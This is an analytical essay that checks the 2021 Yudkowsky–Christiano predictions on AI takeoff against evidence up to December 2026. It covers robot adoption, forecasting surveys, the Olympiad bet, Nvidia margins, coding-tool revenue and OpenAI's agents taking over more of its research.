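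According to Shulman, robotic factories were legal but limited by the number of tasks that robots could do cheaply enough, and this had stopped Tesla's plans for more completely robotic factories. Elon Musk's public account is consistent with this. In April 2018, when production of the Model 3 car was far behind schedule, Musk wrote that excessive automation at Tesla had been his mistake and that humans were underrated. He didn't blame regulators. Tesla is an example of the limit Shulman described, but one company with one generation of machines can't establish the limit for manufacturing in general.

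It also suggests where to look for evidence. If robots fail to spread in hospitals, the cause might be the robots or regulation. If the same happens in lightly regulated factories, a forecaster can more safely attribute it to the robots or their cost, though the obstacle may still be a gripper rather than the AI.

Yudkowsky suspected that Shulman's method left out the usual disasters. He said that in early 2020 it would have predicted that some country would quickly build factories for the new vaccines and let people buy doses before American regulators had approved them. Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals were among the most regulated tenth of the economy. He had lost an even-odds bet that the United States would control the pandemic, but had correctly bet that vaccines would arrive at record speed. He also argued that past growth happened despite a normal amount of stupidity, so forecasts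 based on it already account for that. This is a good answer if AI meets about as much resistance as earlier technologies did.

Demand is another limit, even where there are no legal barriers. Yudkowsky noted that Amazon can't ship ten times as many goods just because its warehouse costs fall to a tenth. If those costs were 10% of the price of a delivered product, the price would fall by only 9%. Shulman replied that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it could still take a lot of business from competitors. But the sales it takes from competitors add little to a country's total output.

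### Slow organisations and fast AI

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with Christiano that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such delays as problems to research, and ask whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

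Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had made the historical case a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compared AI with electricity and the internet, and argued that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

This position leads to nearly the same short-term prediction about economic growth as Yudkowsky's, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky expects institutions to block AI until a system arrives that can bypass them. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to keep constraining AI, and they call the belief that superintelligence will overcome those constraints technological determinism. If AI is highly capable in 2030 and growth is still ordinary, that outcome would be consistent with both views.

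This weakens a sign that Christiano proposed in 2021. He said that a big gap between what AI seemed technically able to do and what it did in the economy would suggest to him that Yudkowsky was right, but slow organisations would produce the same gap without any undiscovered core.

Christiano's prediction could also fail simply because people adopted AI late. He told Yudkowsky that a very fast takeoff was likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds. The technology would have improved gradually, but its effects would arrive all at once. A sudden jump would therefore not by itself show that somebody had found a core of generality. An observer would also have to know what laboratories could have done a year earlier if they had tried.

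### What ten trillion dollars would show

Yudkowsky suggested spending on particular AGI projects as one early sign of who was right. If it passed roughly $50 billion, he thought outsiders should start to weakly suspect that Christiano was. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion would be about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio of 20. Someone who starts at even odds between the two views moves to 20 to 1 in favor of Christiano's, a probability of about 95%. Even someone who starts by giving Christiano's view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, moves to 5 to 1, or about 83%.

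It isn't clear, though, whether the $10 trillion would have to be spent on one project or across the whole industry. Yudkowsky's sentence began with single projects. Christiano's estimate of around $10 trillion was for the whole effort of building transformative AI, including research, data centres, and the production of hardware and software. He had mentioned a hundredth as much, $100 billion at Google, for training one model. An industry could spend $10 trillion on 200 projects of $50 billion each without any project exceeding Yudkowsky's lower figure.

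The ratio should be much smaller if the $10 trillion is spending by the whole industry rather than by a single project. On Yudkowsky's view, companies could spend enormous sums on chatbots and data centres while a cheaper project finds the core, so total spending of $10 trillion would be less surprising than a single project of that size. If the right ratio is 3 instead of 20, someone who started at even odds would move only to 75% for Christiano's view. Yudkowsky also chose 20 by guessing how firmly Christiano expected such spending, and he said his guess might be too high.

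A forecaster must also avoid counting the same evidence more than once. Any industry that has spent $10 trillion has already spent $1 trillion and $5 trillion. If an observer updates at each of those points, the separate ratios should multiply to 20 in total, rather than each being 20.

### Two AGI questions, one with a model Ferrari

The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines predictions from its users, has two questions about general AI, and only the harder one includes physical work. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to pass several tests on a computer, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

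The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a system to pass a tougher conversation test, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine, and to show high competence in a wide range of subjects. The system must also be able to assemble a one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from instructions written for people. It may use suitable robot hardware, and one successful demonstration is enough. The assembly test therefore mostly measures how well the AI can control a robot, and it does not require robots to be cheap, reliable or common.

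| When users made the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI with robotic assembly |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 |
| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The gap between the two dates shrank from about five years to a little over three. The date for the harder milestone moved unevenly. In October 2025 Metaculus users put it at June 2033, and over the next nine months they moved it more than two and a half years earlier. Between 2024 and 2026 the date for weakly general AI moved later by nine months, perhaps because somebody has to run all the required tests on one system.

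These forecasts are very uncertain. In July 2026, the middle half of the combined forecast for weakly general AI ran from September 2026 to November 2029. In December 2024, the middle half for the harder question ran from July 2027 to April 2043.

The three-year gap can't be attributed to robotics alone, because the harder question also has a harder conversation test. The gap also doesn't measure belief in a separate branch. Someone with Yudkowsky's view might expect a very short gap because an AI with the core of generality could soon learn to assemble a model car, and someone with Christiano's view might also expect a short one if robots improve along with general models. A long gap fits best with the idea that robots have problems of their own, such as scarce data or poor hands. A shrinking gap suggests that forecasters have become less worried about those problems.

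### What expert surveys separate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that excluded physical work. In it, AGI meant a commercial system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as a person. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system existed.

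The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. On the same condition, the superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected it in 2047. Combining the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%. Their lower quartile was 2039, which gives about a 20% chance by that year.

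The experts expected AGI without robots about twenty years later than Metaculus users expected AGI with a robot that can build a model car. The choice of respondents and the difficulty of the required desk work can affect a forecast far more than whether the definition includes physical tasks. The survey's definition also depends partly on adoption, because a laboratory prototype doesn't count until somebody sells it at an acceptable price.

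Forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts polled 2,778 AI researchers in the best-known survey to ask separately about intelligence and labour. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116.

That gap of 69 years apparently arose because the researchers thought about whole jobs differently from the tasks that make them up. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The time needed to solve robotics can't explain the gap, since "every task" already includes physical ones, and slow adoption can't either, since both questions were about what would be feasible. Someone who quotes only one of the dates can make the same experts look optimistic or sceptical.

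Forecasts of AI's abilities in recent surveys have also been too low. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that AI would score 14% in 2026 on a set of very hard programming problems, and AI performance outpaced most of the panel's near-term forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. These results are a good reason to move forecast dates for AI's abilities earlier, but a much weaker reason to do the same for factory robots or economic growth, because people can underestimate technical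 progress and still be right about adoption.

### Research first, or broad automation first

By 2025 the argument had shifted from whether growth would precede AGI to which kind of work AI would automate first. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two colleagues published in April 2025, AI automates research first. It takes over programming at a leading laboratory early in 2027, then the rest of AI research, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Superintelligent AIs then design robots and plan the factories to build them, and robots spread through the economy.

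The people behind the scenario disagree about the dates. In a later discussion on the site of the AI Futures Project, which produced it, Lifland explained that Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, based on progress in coding agents, while his own intuition was that it would take longer. Kokotajlo also thought the coder might not have to handle every long task at the start, as long as it improved faster than the tasks it needed to do grew longer. After that stage, they disagreed most about how quickly AI would acquire "research taste", the judgement to pick experiments worth running.

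Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI defended the opposite order in March 2025. They argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, not from research. They also thought a researcher's job requires so many abilities that AI able to do all of it could already do a large share of other jobs. Shulman had made a similar point in 2021, saying that the weaknesses preventing AI from fully automating AI research would also limit it in other sectors.

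Kapoor and colleagues provide some evidence against an early start to automated research. They see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Programming gives quick feedback, unlike choosing a research question, so the first half of *AI 2027* could come true without the second.

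But AI developers have an advantage that Epoch may underrate. They are the first customers for their own tools, and can use them without a licence, a sales team or a new factory. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguished the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software from two slower ones, in which it designs better chips or helps to build more chip factories. Only building factories requires large amounts of physical construction, so the software loop could begin well before robots changed the rest of the economy.

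Christiano's position in 2021 falls between these orders. He thought it very likely that people would use AI mostly to improve hardware and software. He expected hardware and software production and research to make up 10% to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement. Yudkowsky could imagine a smaller version, in which the production of computing capacity started at 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, raising total output by about 7.5%. He said such growth would fit his own picture of the end much better than a general boom would. Faster growth that came mainly from building chips and data centres would therefore be poor evidence that AI was automating the rest of the economy.

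The order in which AGI and capable robots arrive doesn't settle whether general intelligence is a separate technology. *AI 2027* predicts that AGI will grow out of today's coding agents, which is a shared-technology view, but it still puts robots last. A better test is whether each new general model improves programming, research and robot control together. If new models sped up research severalfold but made almost no difference to robots, even with good hardware and eager customers, the main problem in robotics would probably be a separate one.

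## What became of the 2021 predictions

In September 2021 Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano each say roughly what they expected from AI over the next three years, so that somebody could check later. According to the transcript by Christiano and colleagues, a prediction the other man gave a thumbs-up would count for neither side. Cotra wanted a spreadsheet, but Yudkowsky thought that was so much work that nobody would do it.

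The three years ended in September 2024, but few of the predictions had dates. Most of Christiano's were about what would happen before world output doubles in a four-year period, and Yudkowsky's were about what would happen before AGI. Neither has happened yet, so many of the predictions remain open.

| Prediction | Made by | Date or condition | Record to December 2026 | Did the other expect it? |
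|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work in manufacturing halves, with little effect on output | Christiano | Before the four-year doubling | Open, with little sign of it | No |
| Warehouses need half as many people | Christiano | Same | Open | No |
| Robot cars and trucks everywhere | Christiano | Same | Open, partly true of cars | Partly, within ten years |
| Coding tools start below $10 million a year, then double yearly | Christiano | From 2021 | Contradicted, growth was much faster | No firm view |
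| Somebody spends $100 billion training one model | Christiano | Before transformative AI | Open | It would surprise him a little |
| Nvidia loses its markup | Christiano | Within a few years | Contradicted | No firm view |
| AI research becomes automated gradually | Christiano | Before AGI | Borne out so far | No |
| No automated researcher before the four-year doubling begins | Christiano | As stated | Open, but in doubt | No |
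| AI passes from weak to superhuman skill ever faster | Yudkowsky | None | Borne out for mental skills | Largely |
| A major change of architecture | Yudkowsky | By about GPT-6 | Too vague to judge | No |
| Little effect on economic output | Yudkowsky | Until AGI | Borne out so far | Yes, for the early years |
| A self-copying Tesla factory would favour Christiano | Yudkowsky | Before AGI | Open, no such factory | Yes, but only after growth speeds up |
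| No AI passes a demanding Turing test before the economy changes greatly | Both | Before the four-year doubling | Open, but in doubt | Yes |
| AI wins Olympiad gold | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky 16% | 2022 to 2025 | It happened | Both thought it unlikely |

### Factory robots and jobs

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was more optimistic about industrial robots. Factories have so far bought them at an ordinary pace. They installed 603,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics counted about 517,000 for 2021, so installations grew by an average of just under 4% a year.

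Nearly all of the growth in 2025 came from China, which installed 59% of the new robots, as Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. China's installations rose by 20% to 354,000. The rest of the world installed about 249,000, almost exactly the same as in 2024, and installations in Europe fell by 14%. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which is healthy growth but doesn't suggest that learned control is about to transform demand.

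Robots are also still too rare to have halved human work. The federation put the world average at 141 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in 2021 and 162 in 2023. Even if each of the 21 extra robots did the work of five people, they would have replaced only about 1% of the workers.

American job figures support the same conclusion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted between 12 and 13 million factory workers in both 2021 and 2025, while factory output hardly changed. Warehouses employed at least as many people in 2025 as in 2021. Christiano also expected software to replace most of the brokers who negotiate shipping and most of the work in finance and loan origination, but neither field had lost close to that share of its jobs.

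Employment is an imperfect test of the warehouse prediction, because Christiano was predicting how many people a warehouse needs. If a company sells twice as much with the same staff, it needs half as many people per parcel, but nobody loses a job. In October 2025 The New York Times reported on internal documents in which Amazon's robotics team hoped the company could sell twice as many products by 2033 while hiring over 600,000 fewer Americans than it otherwise would. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture of its plans. If the team succeeds, Christiano could be roughly right about Amazon's warehouses even if employment barely changes.

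Christiano also said he would be a little surprised if a company halved its human work but its costs fell by only half as much as you would expect from the saved wages and the price of the robots. He would be more surprised if its costs didn't fall at all. Nobody can apply this test to manufacturing yet, because manufacturers haven't halved their human work.

Humanoid robots have begun to do paid work, but not much of it. Since June 2024, Agility Robotics has rented its robot Digit to the logistics company GXO for a warehouse in Georgia. By November 2025 Digit had moved 100,000 plastic crates there, or about 200 a day, which is as many as one person could move in a morning.

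Yudkowsky would have taken a factory that makes copies of itself, with its own mines, chips and solar panels, as a sign that Christiano's view of the world was right. Tesla has not built one, and still employed more than 100,000 people at the end of 2025. Christiano did not expect such a factory to do its own mining for a long time, because mining is already cheap. He expected factories to be fully automated first, and then a good deal of the work of building them.

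The closest example so far is a factory in China where, according to Rzeczpospolita, the robot maker UBTech has humanoids assembling other humanoids. The Japanese company Fanuc has had robot arms assembling robot arms since the early 2000s, for weeks at a time without people, so this is less of a change than it sounds. In both cases, people built the factory, and other companies supply the chips, motors and metal.

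### Coding tools, Nvidia and the cost of training

Codex, the OpenAI model that first made AI programming popular, was a few weeks old when Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed it. In the transcript, Christiano guessed that its income would climb quickly to a level below $10 million a year and then double annually. GitHub Copilot, the first product built on Codex, went on general sale in June 2022. If its income had started at $10 million a year, doubling annually would have brought it to $80 million in 2025.

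By the end of 2025, two newer products, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, were each bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year. Their combined rate was at least 25 times Christiano's figure. Growing from $10 million to $2 billion in three and a half years means doubling about every five and a half months.

Christiano was therefore right that coding tools would start out nearly useless and become steadily more valuable, but badly wrong about the speed. Whether the growth was smooth depends on the measure. Income across all coding tools rose quickly for years, but Claude Code was earning $1 billion a year about six months after its public release. Yudkowsky had said that he might be talked into betting on "literally anything else but that" against Christiano's forecast. He would have won that bet, but he had no forecast of his own. He had also said that he had no right to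 be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two.

Yudkowsky warned that income might understate the technology's value, because competition could force companies to sell a very useful tool cheaply. The figures above are therefore a lower limit on how useful the tools are to programmers, as long as customers are not overpaying out of enthusiasm.

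Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips AI developers use. He believed Nvidia was selling them for ten times what they cost to make, and could do so only because the market had been too small to attract serious rivals. Google had caught up quickly with its own chips, so he expected the markup to shrink and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet the year before and lost, but said he liked it even more for the next year. He was happy to use TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison.

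From then until the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares rose about eightfold and TSMC's less than threefold. Nvidia's markup also grew, according to its accounts. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later. That means it went from selling at 2.9 times cost to selling at four times cost. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, which is why they are lower than the tenfold markup Christiano had in mind for its AI chips.

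This failure bears on Christiano's wider argument. Yudkowsky had called Nvidia's markup a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs", since on Christiano's model heavy investment should erode anyone's lead. Investment in AI chips rose enormously, and Nvidia still kept its lead for years. But Yudkowsky himself made no prediction about Nvidia, and its lead was in a product that everybody knew to be valuable, not in a neglected idea.

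Total spending has been much closer to Christiano's expectations than to Yudkowsky's. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion in 2025 on data centres and other capital goods, and planned to raise that by more than half in 2026. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said he would start to be surprised if, by the end, AGI had received more investment than a single TSMC chip factory, which costs around $20 billion. OpenAI alone raised $40 billion from investors in one round in 2025. That January it had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion with its partners on data centres over four years. Yudkowsky thought outsiders should begin, weakly, to favour Christiano's view if one project reached $50 billion, which Stargate will far exceed if OpenAI and its partners carry it out.

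No company is known to have spent anything close to $100 billion on training one model. Christiano called that figure only slightly high for the largest such effort, but he meant the period just before AI transforms the economy, and he added that the effort would probably involve big institutional changes and not happen at Google. Data-centre budgets don't show how much a company spent on training one model, because companies use the same chips to train many models and to serve customers.

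### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

The one clear-cut bet between the two men came out of a further exchange in November 2021. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

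In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough to reach the gold-medal standard. Commenters under the post report that a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and that Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits, a measure of how much better one forecast did than another. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky scored log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. Had no AI won gold, Christiano would have scored log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. The scores differ this much because an observer learns little about which of two low probabilities was better when an unlikely event doesn't happen.

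Christiano also wrote in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, which doubles the odds. He would raise his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. The second change would take him from fairly confident to undecided on the main question he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

He thought the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in fields where many people work, because few people had worked on proving theorems by machine. Others thought it was weak evidence about anything. One commenter argued that observers should trust Yudkowsky only about 5% more if he won, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Yudkowsky had revised his estimate less carefully than Christiano, who had first looked up old problems and medal thresholds.

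Christiano made a side prediction that held up better. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. Because people disagree about which problem is hardest, he wrote a rule for choosing it. Problem 6 counted unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases, problem 3 counted. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved. But that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted, and AlphaProof failed to solve it. In 2025, problem 6 counted, and neither gold-standard system solved it.

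How the systems won matters more to whether general intelligence is a separate technology than who won the bet. Several commenters in 2022 had thought the most likely route was a collection of special-purpose solvers, such as one for geometry and another for equations. One of them, who had sat on the jury of a harder contest, thought a dedicated geometry program could already do most of the geometry problems. OpenAI instead used an experimental language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, without tools or internet access. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the result did not come from a narrow method built for the task. Yudkowsky was closer on the date, but we would expect a descendant of commercial chatbots to reach gold if general and narrow AI are the same technology.

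### Faster passages, and what changed inside the models

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from weak to superhuman performance at a task. Cotra suggested testing this kind of claim with MATH, a set of competition problems for secondary-school students. A computer-science doctoral student who didn't much like mathematics had scored about 40% on it, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist had scored 90%. The best model of 2021 scored about 7%.

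Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024. AI took a little over two years to go from beating the student to beating the medallist. Go programs took about four years to get from strong amateur to world champion, and chess programs took decades. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction well, but it also fits Christiano's.

Scores on MATH also rose faster than the earlier trend, which Cotra had said should count in Yudkowsky's favour. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had paid professional forecasters to predict these scores. They expected about 13% in mid-2022 and 52% in mid-2025, so Minerva reached roughly the 2025 figure almost three years early. Cotra and Christiano would have been more impressed by a break in the relation between a model's size and its score. Minerva was a very large model that Google had trained further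 on mathematical text, so at least some of its lead over the forecast came from scale and data rather than a new idea.

The prediction has done much worse for physical skills. Yudkowsky expected something similar for the step from a low-paid welder to a high-paid one, but driverless cars took many years to get from their first competent trips to a public service, and household robots are still slow at tasks an eight-year-old can do.

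His prediction about architecture is harder to score because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its designs. He said "GPT-6 or its kin" might pass an hour-long test in which a person judges whether it is smart, and that it would contain at least one design change since GPT-3 bigger than a new normalisation method. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

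Christiano had tried to make the prediction more specific by naming five possible changes and asking which were large. Yudkowsky was tempted to call one of them, mixture of experts, a small change. In this design only part of the network processes each word, and developers have since adopted it widely. He called it a large change to have the network take random internal actions and use reinforcement learning to reward the useful ones. Christiano pointed out that by these standards the field was already making more than one large change a year, so the prediction would be almost certain to come true.

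The most important change since then partly fits both views. Since o1, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This resembles the random actions that Yudkowsky called large, except that the actions are written words and not events inside the network. It also resembles what Christiano said would be enough, more layers and perhaps a different training objective, because predicting the next word gives too noisy a signal. The reasoning models whose designs are public are still transformers. That favours Christiano a little, though Yudkowsky could fairly say that adding layers to GPT-3 was not enough by itself.

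### Growth, companions and the Turing test

Yudkowsky told Christiano that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look to him like the beginning of Christiano's forecast coming true. He wanted to exclude a year that merely made up for a bad one, which was sensible, since world output grew by about 6% in 2021 as countries reopened. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3% a year from 2023 to 2025, about the same as before the pandemic.

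Yudkowsky correctly predicted that AI would become a large business without changing world output much. But Christiano expected the same of the early years, so neither gets credit under their thumbs-up rule. Even the $400 billion that the four companies spent on AI in 2025 was about 0.35% of world output, which was about $115 trillion.

Yudkowsky also described what people might see by 2031 if AGI had still not arrived: driverless cars, a far better Codex, and AI companions that were both the subject of a moral panic and a $100 billion industry. The first two arrived early, at least in some cities and for some programmers. AI companions have caused enough alarm that California passed a law on them in 2025, but the industry is still far smaller than $100 billion.

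Both men thought that AI would have a substantial economic effect by the time it passed a well-run Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They meant a hard version, with a clever judge who was trying to win and had practised a few times. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges who talked for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarks on how little daily life changed when AI passed the popular version of the test. Five minutes with an ordinary judge is a much easier test than the one Christiano described, but no chatbot in 2021 could have passed it, and world economic growth has not changed since then.

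### Research automated faster than factories

AI began to automate AI research much sooner than it began to automate factory work, which is the clearest surprise for both views. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

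Researchers also gave the agents far more work. Between May and October, the agents' working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but a company would not spend even a fraction of this on a tool its staff found useless.

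No measure of factory automation has moved at anything like this speed. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because it sets a single company that makes the tools against every factory in the world. Factories also started from a much higher level of automation, which research has not yet overtaken. Machines had taken over most welding of car bodies decades before any AI could run an experiment.

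Part of the improvement may also come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Agents' success still varies widely, from 79% of the work of monitoring training runs to 35% of launching them and 25% of writing the software that runs finished models for customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that they remain weak at planning experiments, and that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to fix. According to Infobae, researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with an agent, and one said that the agent had supplied key insights.

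Much more agent labour has so far produced only slightly faster progress. OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI puts the pace for the whole field at 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two figures are comparable, OpenAI is improving about 17% faster than the field. Christiano's milestone, a doubling of the speed of AI research as a whole, would need something like 28 points a year.

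Christiano did predict how the change would happen. When Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that comes after the end of the world, Christiano answered that AI would automate the research gradually, before the end. A success rate that climbs unevenly over several months, while people still choose the direction, seems to fit his description.

The order of events fits Christiano's prediction less well. He expected that AI would not be able to run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 unaided before the four-year doubling of the world economy began. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). Experiments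 from 2020 are mostly smaller than those OpenAI runs now, and their code is public, so such a system can probably repeat many of them. Christiano could answer that an intern who needs direction isn't a researcher. He could also answer that the doubling is just beginning, but that would require world growth to jump from about 3% to an average of 19% a year almost at once.

He had also said he would think he was living in Yudkowsky's world if he saw a giant project in which a company like Google automated itself without much effect on the outside economy. OpenAI's effort is starting to look like a small version of that, though not a clear one, since OpenAI sells the same agents to everybody and other companies pay billions of dollars for them.

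Yudkowsky deserves some credit for the order of events, because he expected physical industry to change late. He placed factories that build factories well after AGI, while Christiano expected robots to halve factory work before anything dramatic happened. But Yudkowsky mostly blamed regulators for the delay, and regulation doesn't explain why robots can't fold a shirt at human speed. He also didn't predict a long period in which AI does a growing share of research. The sequence so far is closer to the one in *AI 2027*, which put research first and robots last, but coding agents were already on sale when Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in 2025.
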